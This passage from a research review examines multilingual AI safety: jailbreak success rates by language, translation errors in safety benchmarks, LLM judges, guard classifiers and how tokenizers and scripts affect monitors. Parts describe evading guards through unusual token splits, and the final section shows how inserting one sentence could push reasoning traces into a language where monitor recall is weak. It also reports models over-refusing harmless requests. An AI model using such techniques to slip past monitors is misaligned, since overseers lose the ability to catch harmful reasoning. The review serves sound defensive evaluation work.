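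The data alone don't determine how much of the difficulty belongs to γ and how much to τ. Adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, and assumed that their τ values were close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have small gaps and a few have large ones.

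The anchors are a weak point. In simulations where half the prompts had a language-specific gap and all the gaps went the same way, 60% of the selected anchors had such a gap, which is worse than picking at random. When the gaps followed a pattern like that in the real data, the share was 27%. Any fault that affects all prompts in a language equally, such as stiff translations or a lenient grader, also ends up in γ and looks like a property of the language.

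Still, the fitted model distinguished safe from unsafe answers well, with an AUC of 0.94 on answers left out of the fitting. Predictions based only on language had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and those based only on model identity had an AUC of 0.70.

### Models that are least safe in English

English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The 22 cases aren't independent, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English had the highest rate in 6 of 16 models.

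Grok's configurations without reasoning gave unsafe answers 35% of the time in English and 19% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10% and 7%. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its differences between languages are probably small.

Other studies have found similar cases. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), English was the safest of ten languages for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish. Attacks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English against GPT-5 (11% versus 18%) and Mistral's Pixtral Large (32% versus 51%), and equally often against Claude (11%).

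Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on part of XSafety, with one answer per prompt and 53 configurations. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal isn't an artefact of MultiJail. It also means that, for these 16 configurations, whether English came out worst depended on the benchmark.

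One possible explanation is that a harmful prompt works best in the language it was first written in. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the pattern recurred on XSafety. But they describe the prompts in both benchmarks as written in English and then translated, so the XSafety result can't rule it out. Their better argument is that such an effect should appear in every model family, and it doesn't.

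### Checks on comprehension and on the judge

Javanese might look safer than English only because a model misunderstood the requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1-mini to check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the prompt.

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after correction |
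|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes the result, but the audit counted any answer that engaged with the prompt's content as genuine. If a model misread a request for a weapon as a question about a tool and answered that question, the audit would have missed the error. The team also read 300 prompt-answer pairs from configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is better evidence that Grok understood the requests.

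GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its grades and agreed with it on whether the answer was safe in 93% and 97% of cases. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the team used Google Translate for the other languages, so both GPT-5.2 and the people checking it may have missed some errors.

The team also compared GPT-5.2 with two other judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three disagreed on 9.5% of English answers and 16% of Javanese ones. Using Claude as the judge raised the unsafe rate of one GPT-4o-mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. When unsafe rates are this low, changing the judge could easily change which language has the highest rate, but it is unlikely to explain Grok's much larger gap.

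Translating answers before grading them can also introduce errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that judging 163 Igbo answers in translation instead of the original changed 45 harm labels. Of these, 31 were in one direction and 14 in the other, so translation shifted the overall harm rate as well as adding noise.

### Prompts that fail in particular languages

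Bad translation explains little of the variation in τ, the gap specific to one prompt in one language. Automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts correlated with τ even more weakly.

A few prompts can still contain serious errors even if the correlation is weak. The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the sample, although native speakers were supposed to have written MultiJail's translations. Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme gaps. In Bengali, a question about how to "hot-wire" a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine".

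The judge marked 57% of the answers to the Bengali car question as unsafe. Models may have inferred the original meaning from the mention of a car alarm, or the judge may have marked answers to an innocent question as unsafe. Either way, the result is poor evidence of how often models help car thieves who ask in Bengali.

This prompt also affects one of the paper's broader findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps occur more often in physical categories of harm, such as theft and weapons, than in abstract ones such as discrimination. Theft has the highest average τ, at 4.02 across 18 prompt-language pairs. Seven of those pairs are the hot-wiring question in different languages, with values from 5.03 to 8.56. Without them, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. Theft therefore ranks first only because of this one prompt, though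 the average for weapons, 2.70, is still higher than that for discrimination.

Mistranslation can't explain the extreme gaps on prompts that native speakers considered perfectly translated. The speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of the 30 such cases the researchers asked them about. Some prompts mentioned the FBI or US Social Security numbers, which may not signal the same danger in Bengali. Others seemed less threatening or more formal in the target language even though the meaning was the same. But the speakers didn't assess a comparison group of well-translated prompts with ordinary gaps. MultiJail contains many American references, so a similar share of those prompts might also have seemed foreign. Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

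They also found almost no correlation (0.011) between τ and the number of tokens in a translated prompt relative to its English original. This is weaker evidence against the tokenizer view than it seems, because if a tokenizer breaks up all Bengali text badly, the damage affects every prompt and ends up in γ, which this test leaves out.

Some prompts don't belong in the benchmark in any language. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. A model that sensibly answers them may look less safe than one that refuses everything.

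### Attacks written for English

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested how much the wording of an attack contributes to the gap. The researchers used 1,235 harmful requests about topics such as terrorism and organised crime, in English and Korean. Where a request mentioned American institutions or places, they also wrote versions with Korean equivalents to vary the language and setting separately.

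On requests with no local references, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The average difference was about 10 points on a 100-point scale. On requests that named local institutions, changing the setting from the US to Korea lowered the score by a further 4 points on average.

The requests used persuasion tactics that experts had refined against American models. A translator can preserve the meaning of such a prompt and still lose the wording that made it work. Lee and colleagues therefore asked for the same harmful content directly, without the tactics. The average gap between the languages in how often the models complied was only 0.9 points.

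That average combines opposite effects. The five closed models from American companies complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, but the five general-purpose open models complied 6 points more often. With the original prompts, the open models had seemed safer in Korean. Both tests used the same models, languages and harmful aims, so the English wording of the attacks probably produced much of that apparent safety.

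Greater caution accounts for some of the remaining difference. Models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B let almost no attacks through but also refused many harmless prompts in every language. Al Sahili and colleagues found that, outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones.

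### A study of 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure is how often a model gave an unsafe answer to the translation of a prompt it answered safely in English. The averages ranged from 22% to 44% across models.

This measure excludes prompts that a model answers unsafely in English, but it can exceed zero even when language has no effect. Suppose a model answers 20% of prompts unsafely, at random, in every language. Of the prompts it answers safely in English, it will answer 20% unsafely in translation. Running the English prompts a second time would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

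Unsafe answers were concentrated in some language families, which were broadly the same across the ten models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company's account of what appears to be the same data, reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in two mainly African families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Word order had no meaningful effect. The company used commercial machine translation and had people check samples.

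Migone found that the shared ranking of families was confounded with degenerate translations, which are too broken to work as normal text. All the models received the same translations, so bad ones could make them all fail in the same languages. The ranking therefore can't show that those families are harder for models to handle safely.

The ranking of the families differed between models, and these differences were statistically significant and survived every control Migone applied. A bad translation alone can't easily explain why one model does worse than another in the same family, though models may react differently to the same broken text. Even in the ranking of models by overall safety, nine of the ten changed places across three ways of calculating the same rate from the same answers.

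### Gaps that survive correction

Many studies still find more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues conclude in their review. But many of these studies use the same translated prompts, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. A mistranslation in MultiJail, for example, can affect every study that relies on it. It's more useful to ask whether translation errors are large enough to explain the gaps than to count studies.

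For small open models, the tests probably aren't mistaking translation errors for model failures. In Aziz and colleagues' study, average refusals of harmful prompts fell from 88% in high-resource languages to 44% in low-resource ones. If 11% of the prompts lost all their harmful meaning in translation, as a pessimistic reading of MultiJail's error rate suggests, refusals would fall by only about 10 points. Translation would have to make half the prompts harmless to explain the whole drop. Gemma also refused most of the Swahili prompts that Qwen answered, so those prompts were evidently still harmful after translation.

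Lee and colleagues' direct requests support the same conclusion, since the open models complied more often in Korean even though professional translators produced the Korean versions. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* also reports that models tended to give more unsafe answers in languages where their general accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70).

Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models and still found the usual pattern. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The gap exceeded the language's general difficulty on 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Answers to repeated prompts also varied more in low-resource languages.

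The English reversal therefore limits the general claim but does not overturn it. Low-resource languages are a weakness of many open models and some closed ones. For other closed models, English can be the least safe language, at least on prompts that people wrote in English.

### From refusals to monitors

A chat model can detect harm and still comply, while a monitor only has to report the harm it detects. Lee and colleagues examined traces from models that answered one version of a request safely and another harmfully. In about a third of these cases, the model identified the manipulative tactic in its trace but complied anyway. A refusal test counts such an answer as a failure, but the trace would give a monitor an explicit warning.

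That warning was less common when the Korean version was more harmful. The trace alone identified the tactic in 20.5% of those cases, compared with 36.8% when the Korean version was safer. Neither the trace nor the answer showed any awareness of it in 48.2% and 33.8% of cases, respectively. A monitor may therefore have fewer signs of the tactic to detect when Korean answers are harmful, but the analysis covers only cases where the outcomes differed and can't establish why.

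The same study also tested how well LLM judges detect harm in answers, which is more direct evidence about LLM monitors. The researchers tried every panel of three from 24 judge configurations and compared the verdicts with human labels. The best panel on the original English material had an F1 of 0.88 there but only 0.75 on Korean requests with a Korean setting. A different panel reached 0.86 on the Korean material, so that material wasn't impossible to judge.

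Part of that drop comes from picking the best of 2,024 panels on a fairly small labelled sample. The winner's score was partly luck and would probably fall on new English material too. A fair test would choose the panel on one set of English answers, then compare its scores on fresh English and Korean answers. It should also count missing verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it gave verdicts only 77% of the time because it refused to assess some of the material.

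Translation errors would similarly distort a test of monitors. Suppose a monitor catches 64% of bad English traces, has a 5% false positive rate and works equally well in another language. If one in ten bad traces loses its harmful meaning in translation, the monitor will flag only about 5% of those, and its measured recall will fall to 58%. The monitor would appear to be weaker in that language, although it correctly passed most of the altered traces.

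Using native text matters especially for guard classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English safety data. A guard trained on translated text may do well on a translated test but poorly on traces that a model wrote directly in Hindi.

Researchers could also fit the item response model to monitors, with traces in place of prompts and correct verdicts in place of safe answers. They would need to estimate each language's difficulty separately for harmful and harmless traces. Comparing the two estimates would show whether a language shifts all of a monitor's scores, which a new threshold can fix, or narrows the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless traces.

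## Whether the effects of data, script and tokenizer can be separated

Scarce training data, non-Latin script and a tokenizer that breaks words into fragments tend to affect the same languages, so they often predict the same failures. The table shows this overlap in three pairs of languages. The English and Nepali figures come from Regmi and colleagues, and the German and Greek figures are Ovcharov's averages over six tokenizers. The Hausa and Tigrinya figures come from *Parallel Tokenizers* by Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), who trained one tokenizer on 13 low-resource languages.

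| Language | Script | Available text | Tokens per word | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | Very large | 1.24 | Llama 3 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | Small | 3.76 | Llama 3 |
| German | Latin | Large | 1.76 | Average of six |
| Greek | Greek | Medium | 3.09 | Average of six |
| Hausa | Latin | Small | 1.38 | Shared by 13 languages |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | Very small | 2.61 | Shared by 13 languages |

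In each pair, the second language has less text, a non-Latin script and higher fertility.

### Languages that break the pattern

Swahili uses the Latin alphabet but has little training text, while Russian uses Cyrillic and has a great deal. A monitor should therefore do better in Russian if data matters most, and in Swahili if script does. The refusal rates in Aziz and colleagues' study suggest that data matters more, since Qwen2.5-7B refused far more harmful prompts in Greek and Hebrew than in Swahili. But such languages also differ in grammar and in how closely they are related to well-resourced ones.

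Swahili and Amharic both have little training text, so a gap between them would suggest that the script or the tokenizer matters. It wouldn't show which, because Amharic uses a different script and also takes more tokens per word (2.43, against 1.65 for Swahili, with Al Kautsar and Koto's shared tokenizer). Belarusian and Tajik are both written in Cyrillic, so script can't explain why Ivanova found far more compliance with harmful requests in Tajik. However, Belarusian also benefits from its similarity to Russian.

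Oromo is written in Latin letters, but its fertility is 2.40 tokens per word, almost as high as Amharic's. The tokenizer probably learned so few Oromo words because there is very little Oromo text, which makes the effect of fertility hard to separate from that of scarce data. Because fertility depends partly on script and the amount of data, an analysis that adjusts for it may also remove part of the effect of scarce data.

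### Regressions across languages

A regression can estimate several effects at once, but it has trouble when the predictors move together. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is

1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be if they were unrelated. At r = 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so a study would need about five times as many languages for the same precision.

*The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 of its regressions, across ten models and five exam subjects. The paper notes that these slopes probably mix the effects of tokenization and scarce data. *DEPART* (2026) included more predictors in one model. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose by about 3.7 percentage points per standard deviation of resource level, while the interval for fertility included zero. Fertility may still matter, because the model also included script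 and language family, which overlap with it. Shah and colleagues linked script and family to sycophancy, but their regression had too many categories for its 38 languages to be conclusive. The script gap in Ovalle and colleagues' traces shrank when Korean was excluded.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence for an effect of data. It measures a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that corresponds to the model's role as an assistant. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted how strong this direction was and how closely it matched the English one, even in a regression that included fertility, so fertility doesn't fully account for the link with data. Nobody has shown that the strength of this direction affects how well a model judges a trace.

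### A controlled study of 54 tokenizers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the tokenizer themselves. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison had the same architecture, number of parameters (1.27 billion), training corpus in 31 languages and number of training tokens. The tokenizers differed in the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, the rule that first splits text into chunks, the encoding of characters and the text used to train them.

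The main score was bits per byte (BPB), which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of B bytes that the tokenizer splits into tokens t₁ to t_N,

BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A lower score is better. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 100-byte sentence into 25 tokens and another's splits it into 40. If the first model needs 4 bits per token and the second needs 2.5, both need 100 bits in total and score 1.0 bits per byte.

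Bits per byte (BPB) can be used to compare tokenizers fairly within one language, but not to compare languages. The test set has the same sentences in every language, but the average sentence takes 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. A model that needed 150 bits for the sentence in each language would score 1.21 BPB in Chinese, 0.94 in German and 0.42 in Bengali. Meister and colleagues therefore also checked their main results in bits per sentence.

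Changing the tokenizer affected scores in all 31 languages more than retraining with a new random seed did. Of the 54 tokenizers, 16 came first in at least one language. Scores tended to vary more across tokenizers in languages with a smaller share of the training text (the correlation was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't separate words with spaces). Russian, with 18% of the text, varied least relative to its average score, so a non-Latin script doesn't by itself make a language sensitive to the tokenizer. Chinese varied most in BPB despite having the sixth-largest share of the text, but Bengali and Tamil varied more than Chinese in bits per sentence.

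Some of this pattern may be noise, because scores in languages with less text also varied more between random seeds.

### Leaving a language out, or giving it more

Meister and colleagues also varied which languages the tokenizer was trained on, while still training the language models on all 31. The table shows the change in average BPB for one tokenizer design, compared with a version trained on each language in proportion to its available text.

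| Tokenizer's training text | Change in average BPB |
|---|---|
| English only | +0.039 |
| Six languages with the most text | +0.020 |
| 21 languages with the most text | +0.012 |
| Equal shares for the 30 languages other than English | +0.011 |
| Largest shares for the languages with the least text | +0.026 |

For scale, a similar model in *TokEval* averaged 1.19, so even the English-only tokenizer made prediction only about 3% worse on average.

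Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training raised its BPB in all 31 cases. Some of this increase comes from training data instead of fragmentation. The models trained on a fixed number of tokens, and a tokenizer that hadn't learned a language usually split its text into more tokens. The model therefore typically saw only about 82% as much text in that language as it would have if the tokenizer had learned it. Training the tokenizer on fewer languages also made the average score across all languages somewhat worse.

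Giving languages with little text a larger share didn't help them either. With equal shares, the 15 languages with the smallest original shares got worse in all five designs the researchers tried. When they reversed the shares, Tamil received the largest share and got worse the most, with a rise of 0.267. The researchers adjusted the training length to match, so seeing less text overall did not cause this.

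They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the added tokens. A vocabulary entry for a whole Tamil word is useful only if the word appears often enough in training for the model to learn its meaning. Repeated data seems to make the problem worse. The main models were trained on the same text two to three times. When no document was repeated, Tamil's rise was about half as large, and the penalty no longer fell mainly on languages with little text.

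The tokenizer's effect depends on the amount of training data, so a developer who adds Tamil words to a monitor's tokenizer without adding Tamil text to its training could make the monitor worse.

Even this study couldn't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of script. Of the ten languages with the least text, six use a non-Latin script, compared with seven of the other 21. Whether a language had a non-Latin script accounted on its own for 17% of the differences in sensitivity to the tokenizer, while the amount of text accounted for 8%. But the effect of non-Latin script was no longer significant once the analysis marked Chinese, Japanese and Thai separately, and the effect of the amount of text became significant when all three were removed.

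The study also measures text prediction rather than harm detection. A small improvement in predicting the next word might not change any of a monitor's verdicts, and a monitor could fail on a few important words even if it predicted text well on average.

### Fertility as a warning sign

Fertility is easy to measure, but it may be an unreliable way for developers to guess where a monitor will fail. In *TokEval*, the link between higher fertility and worse prediction reversed when most of the languages were absent from training.

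The paper attributes the reversal to overconfidence. A tokenizer specialised in a few languages splits an unfamiliar one into short, byte-like pieces, and the model spreads its predictions widely. A broader tokenizer produces longer pieces that resemble words in languages the model knows, so the model makes confident mistakes. The loss on a token is 4 bits if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/16, and about 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,000.

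The fairest tokenizer in *TokEval* used nearly the same number of tokens for a given sentence in every language, but its model predicted text worse than most models whose tokenizers were built with the same family of algorithms.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, tested how well models cope with changes in spelling and form. They trained 14 models with existing tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and starting values, on English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers then altered simple multiple-choice questions, for example by adding typing errors, writing Chinese in Latin letters or typing Turkish without its special characters. The score was the relative loss of accuracy:

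(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries trained only on English, had the smallest average loss, 17%. The other 13 tokenizers, including multilingual ones with about eight times as many entries, lost 22% to 27%. ByT5, which uses single bytes and so has the highest fertility, tied for the second-smallest loss. Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither fertility nor vocabulary size explained the differences. They suggest that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word in much the same way wherever it appears.

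TokenMonster's model had a small loss, but it was also less accurate on the original questions. A model that falls from 70% to 58% loses a smaller share of its accuracy than one that falls from 80% to 64% (17% against 20%), but it still gives fewer right answers. The average also includes English questions and scientific notation. TokenMonster's result shows that an English-only tokenizer can be robust in other languages, but not that it is a good choice for a Turkish monitor.

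### A new tokenizer for 13 languages

Al Kautsar and Koto's experiment is closer to monitoring because it tested classifiers of hate speech and emotion. An ordinary multilingual tokenizer gives the English word *eat* and its Hausa equivalent *ci* separate entries, so the model must learn their meanings separately. Al Kautsar and Koto built a tokenizer for each language and used Google Translate to give words with the same meaning the same entry. About 61% of the entries matched across languages. They trained one model with these parallel tokenizers and another with a single shared tokenizer, both on Wikipedia text in the same 13 languages.

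Average fertility fell from 1.89 to 1.57, and fertility in Tigrinya fell from 2.61 to 1.83. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on all the labelled data, first for models trained from scratch and then for models that started from mBERT, an older multilingual model.

| Test | Shared, from scratch | Parallel, from scratch | Shared, from mBERT | Parallel, from mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
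| Hate speech (AfriHate) | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| Emotion (EthioEmo) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Emotion (BRIGHTER) | 48.3 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 50.3 |

When models were trained from scratch, the parallel tokenizers improved all three scores. The gains on emotion were statistically significant, but the gain on hate speech was far smaller than the variation between random seeds. When training started from mBERT, hate-speech detection got slightly worse and only one emotion test improved. The hate-speech benefit was larger when the classifier had no labelled examples in the test language, which is the usual situation for a guard in a language its developer never covered. In that setting, F1 rose from 37.3 to 40.7.

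The experiment shows that a different tokenizer design can help a classifier without more text, but it doesn't show that lower fertility was the reason. The new model also used the same entry for words with the same meaning, received an extra signal that identified the language, and had a different learning rate. A fairer test of fertility would keep the separate tokenizers and the language signal but assign the word entries at random.

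### Hundreds of grammatical features, largely one signal

Adding grammar to the comparison makes the problem harder. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) uses 387 features from two databases of language structure to predict how much training on one language helps a model in another, for every ordered pair of 24 languages.

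With all 387 features, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.705 for languages left out of the fitting. With only the most important feature, it was 0.622. The researchers conclude that the features mostly carry one coarse signal, but the 0.622 overstates how well a single feature predicts, because they chose that feature using all the languages, including those held out for testing. When they chose it without the held-out language, the correlation fell to 0.467. Ten features chosen in this stricter way reached 0.692, almost as high as the full set, so the features are still highly redundant. The features ranked most important also changed almost completely depending on which language was left out.

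A study might find that monitors do worse in languages that put the verb last, when the cause is actually among the dozens of other features that tend to occur with that word order. Even if none of 387 features had any effect, testing each one separately at the 5% level would produce about 19 significant results by chance, on average.

Script alone doesn't explain the grammatical signal, since predictions held up when Harmsen and colleagues left out every language in a given script. But a comparison model that used only script, language family, region and amount of Wikipedia text reached 0.62, and 24 languages were too few to show that grammar was a better predictor.

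### One language in two scripts

Writing the same sentences in two scripts keeps vocabulary, grammar and meaning constant. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) did this by using a language model to convert 2,049 Bangla prompts to Latin letters. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that three guard classifiers and three general models labelled safe.

| System | Missed in Bangla script | Missed in Latin script |
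|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 52% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 60% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Command A+ | 49% | 88% |

Eight of the nine systems in the study missed more when the Bangla was converted to Latin script. If non-Latin letters were the problem, the conversion should have helped, especially since it cut most letters from three bytes to one. A more likely reason is that the models were trained on less Bangla in Latin letters, so the comparison changes how familiar the text is as well as its script.

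Kabir and colleagues then trained their own small classifier on the same labelled prompts in one script and tested it on both. When the training and test scripts matched, its average F1 across four levels of harm was 87 in Bangla script and 80 in Latin script. When they differed, it scored 39 on Latin text and 45 on Bangla text. With equal numbers of labelled examples, the scripts differed by seven points, while having no training examples in the test script lowered F1 by more than 40. Script seems to matter here mainly because it determines which training examples a classifier can use.

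*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) helps explain this. It reports that models process the two written forms of a language through largely separate internal units. They did so even in Russian, where they performed nearly as well with Latin letters as with Cyrillic, so a shortage of training text can't be the only cause.

The Bangla results have two limits. Nobody checked the automatic conversions by hand, and real users spell Bangla in Latin letters in many ways. Most of the harmless prompts were product complaints built from templates, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless text that looks harmful.

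Results on other tasks are similar but less consistent. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, models answered 76.5% of questions correctly in the native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. Qwen3-32B scored 23 points higher in the native script in Malayalam but slightly lower in Punjabi. *Script Gap* (2025) had models sort health messages by urgency, and they did worse on messages in Latin letters. Converting those messages back to the native script removed most of the gap, so the messages themselves weren't harder.

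### Matched amounts of training text

The Bangla experiment matched the labelled examples but not the models' pretraining text. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) matched the pretraining text too. For each of six languages, they trained small models from scratch on the same documents, in either the original script or Latin letters, with a separate tokenizer for each version.

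Averaged over five language tasks, the scores for native and Latin script were 80.3 and 80.7 in Arabic, 81.0 and 80.7 in Hindi, and 81.8 and 81.6 in Russian. The Chinese score dropped from 78.4 to 74.1, because many characters with different meanings have the same spelling in Latin letters. A more precise spelling system recovered about half the loss.

For Arabic, Hindi and Russian, this is strong evidence that the script itself does little harm when a model has enough text in it and a tokenizer made for it. It doesn't show the same for the tokenizers that monitors actually use, which must share one vocabulary among many languages. None of the five tasks involved detecting harm, and all six languages have plenty of text. Repeating the experiment with a few megabytes of Amharic would show whether the result also holds when text is scarce.

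### One monitor with two tokenizers

The equivalent experiment for tokenization would train the same monitor twice on the same text, with a different tokenizer each time. Al Kautsar and Koto's classifiers come closest, but they differ in too many other ways. Regmi and colleagues' pair of tokenizers would be a better starting point, because they differ only in whether vowel signs count as part of a word, yet one produces three times as many tokens as the other in Nepali. A team could train a small guard model with each tokenizer and compare the models' recall on Nepali traces at the same false positive rate. The team would need to match the amount of text as well as the number of tokens, for the reason shown in Meister and colleagues' study.

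Another test requires no training. A monitor's vocabulary usually contains both long and short tokens, so the same English sentence can be split into a few tokens or many. Researchers could split English traces into as many tokens per word as Hindi traces have, then measure how much recall falls while language, script and meaning stay the same. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which unusual splits got harmful text past LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, though those splits were an attack. The English test would probably overstate how much splitting reduces recall in Hindi, because English is rarely split this way in a monitor's training data, while Hindi may often be.

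Researchers could vary data, script and tokenizer in one experiment with Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. They could train guards in each script, with much or little Serbian text, and with a tokenizer that splits words into few or many pieces. They should train each of the eight combinations several times with different random seeds. Native speakers should write the test traces, including harmless ones in which the agent considers a misdeed and rejects it.

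Suppose the Cyrillic guards had the following recall at a 5% false positive rate:

| Tokenizer | Much Serbian text | Little Serbian text |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 60% | 45% |
| Fragmenting | 56% | 30% |

The worst guard is 30 points behind the best. If its developer adds text first, recall rises by 26 points, and a better tokenizer then adds 4. If the developer improves the tokenizer first, recall rises by 15 points, and the text then adds another 15. The tokenizer therefore accounts for either 4 or 15 points of the gap, depending on the order of the changes, and both figures are correct. Meister and colleagues' results suggest that real monitors may behave like this, since the choice of tokenizer mattered most in the languages with the least text.

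## How often monitors must read other languages, and whether translation helps

The script and grammar of Hindi affect a monitor only when a trace is in Hindi. Many models reason in English whatever language the user writes in, and when they don't, a developer can translate the trace before the monitor reads it. The evidence on what language models reason in comes mostly from open models answering maths and exam questions. The most detailed evidence on translation comes from classifiers of toxic comments.

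### Which language models reason in

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) examined traces from several recent open models on multilingual maths and general-knowledge tests. The models nearly always reasoned in English, even when they answered in the language of the question. A monitor may therefore not need to read Hindi to check the reasoning behind a Hindi answer.

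Figures for smaller models depend on how researchers count. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that Qwen3-4B reasoned in the user's language less than 1% of the time by default. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, found Japanese in 33% to 43% of Qwen3-8B's traces on three Japanese benchmarks, but counted any trace with at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script. An English trace that quoted a Japanese phrase from the question would therefore count.

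Models often fail to reason in a particular language even when explicitly told to. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 370 questions in 11 languages, telling them which language to think in. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 complied on 94% of school maths problems but only 46% of competition problems. The table shows the languages an automatic detector found in this model's traces on the competition problems when the question was in the requested language.

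| Requested language | Requested language used | English used | Chinese used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bengali | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| German | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Thai | 42% | 16% | 36% |
| Swahili | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Japanese | 9% | 0% | 80% |
| French | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Neither script nor the amount of available text predicts this pattern. The model almost always switched from French to English, even though French uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of text, but it stayed in Bengali, which has its own script and far less text.

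The medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026) includes a small check of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, with 15 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. All 15 Chinese answers had a visible trace, mainly in Chinese, and seven of the nine visible Japanese traces were mainly in Japanese. All seven visible Thai traces were mainly in English, but the sample is tiny. Even if only 65% of the model's Thai traces were mainly in English, all seven would be about 5% of the time.

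Models sometimes switch to languages other than English when they reason. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 14,000 traces from 17 models. The models reasoned mainly in English for prompts in most languages, but often mainly in Chinese for prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) reports that Claude did part of its reasoning in Russian on Kazakh questions, which the researchers could identify because one of them speaks both languages. A developer who tests a monitor only in its users' languages may therefore miss some of the languages the monitor will have to read.

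None of these studies gives rates for the leading closed models of late 2026, whose raw traces outsiders usually can't see. The models' developers could easily measure these rates and publish them.

Even rare non-English traces can matter. In the earlier threshold example, recall was 64% in English and 26% in a language where the scores of harmful and harmless traces lay closer together. If 95% of bad traces were in English and the rest in that language, overall recall would be 62%, and an operator might never notice the weakness. But Qi and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter model's compliance with the requested reasoning language on competition problems from 46% to 98% by starting each trace with a short sentence in that language. Someone able to insert such a sentence could move nearly all the bad traces into the weaker language, and overall recall would fall towards 26%.

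### What it costs to reason in another language

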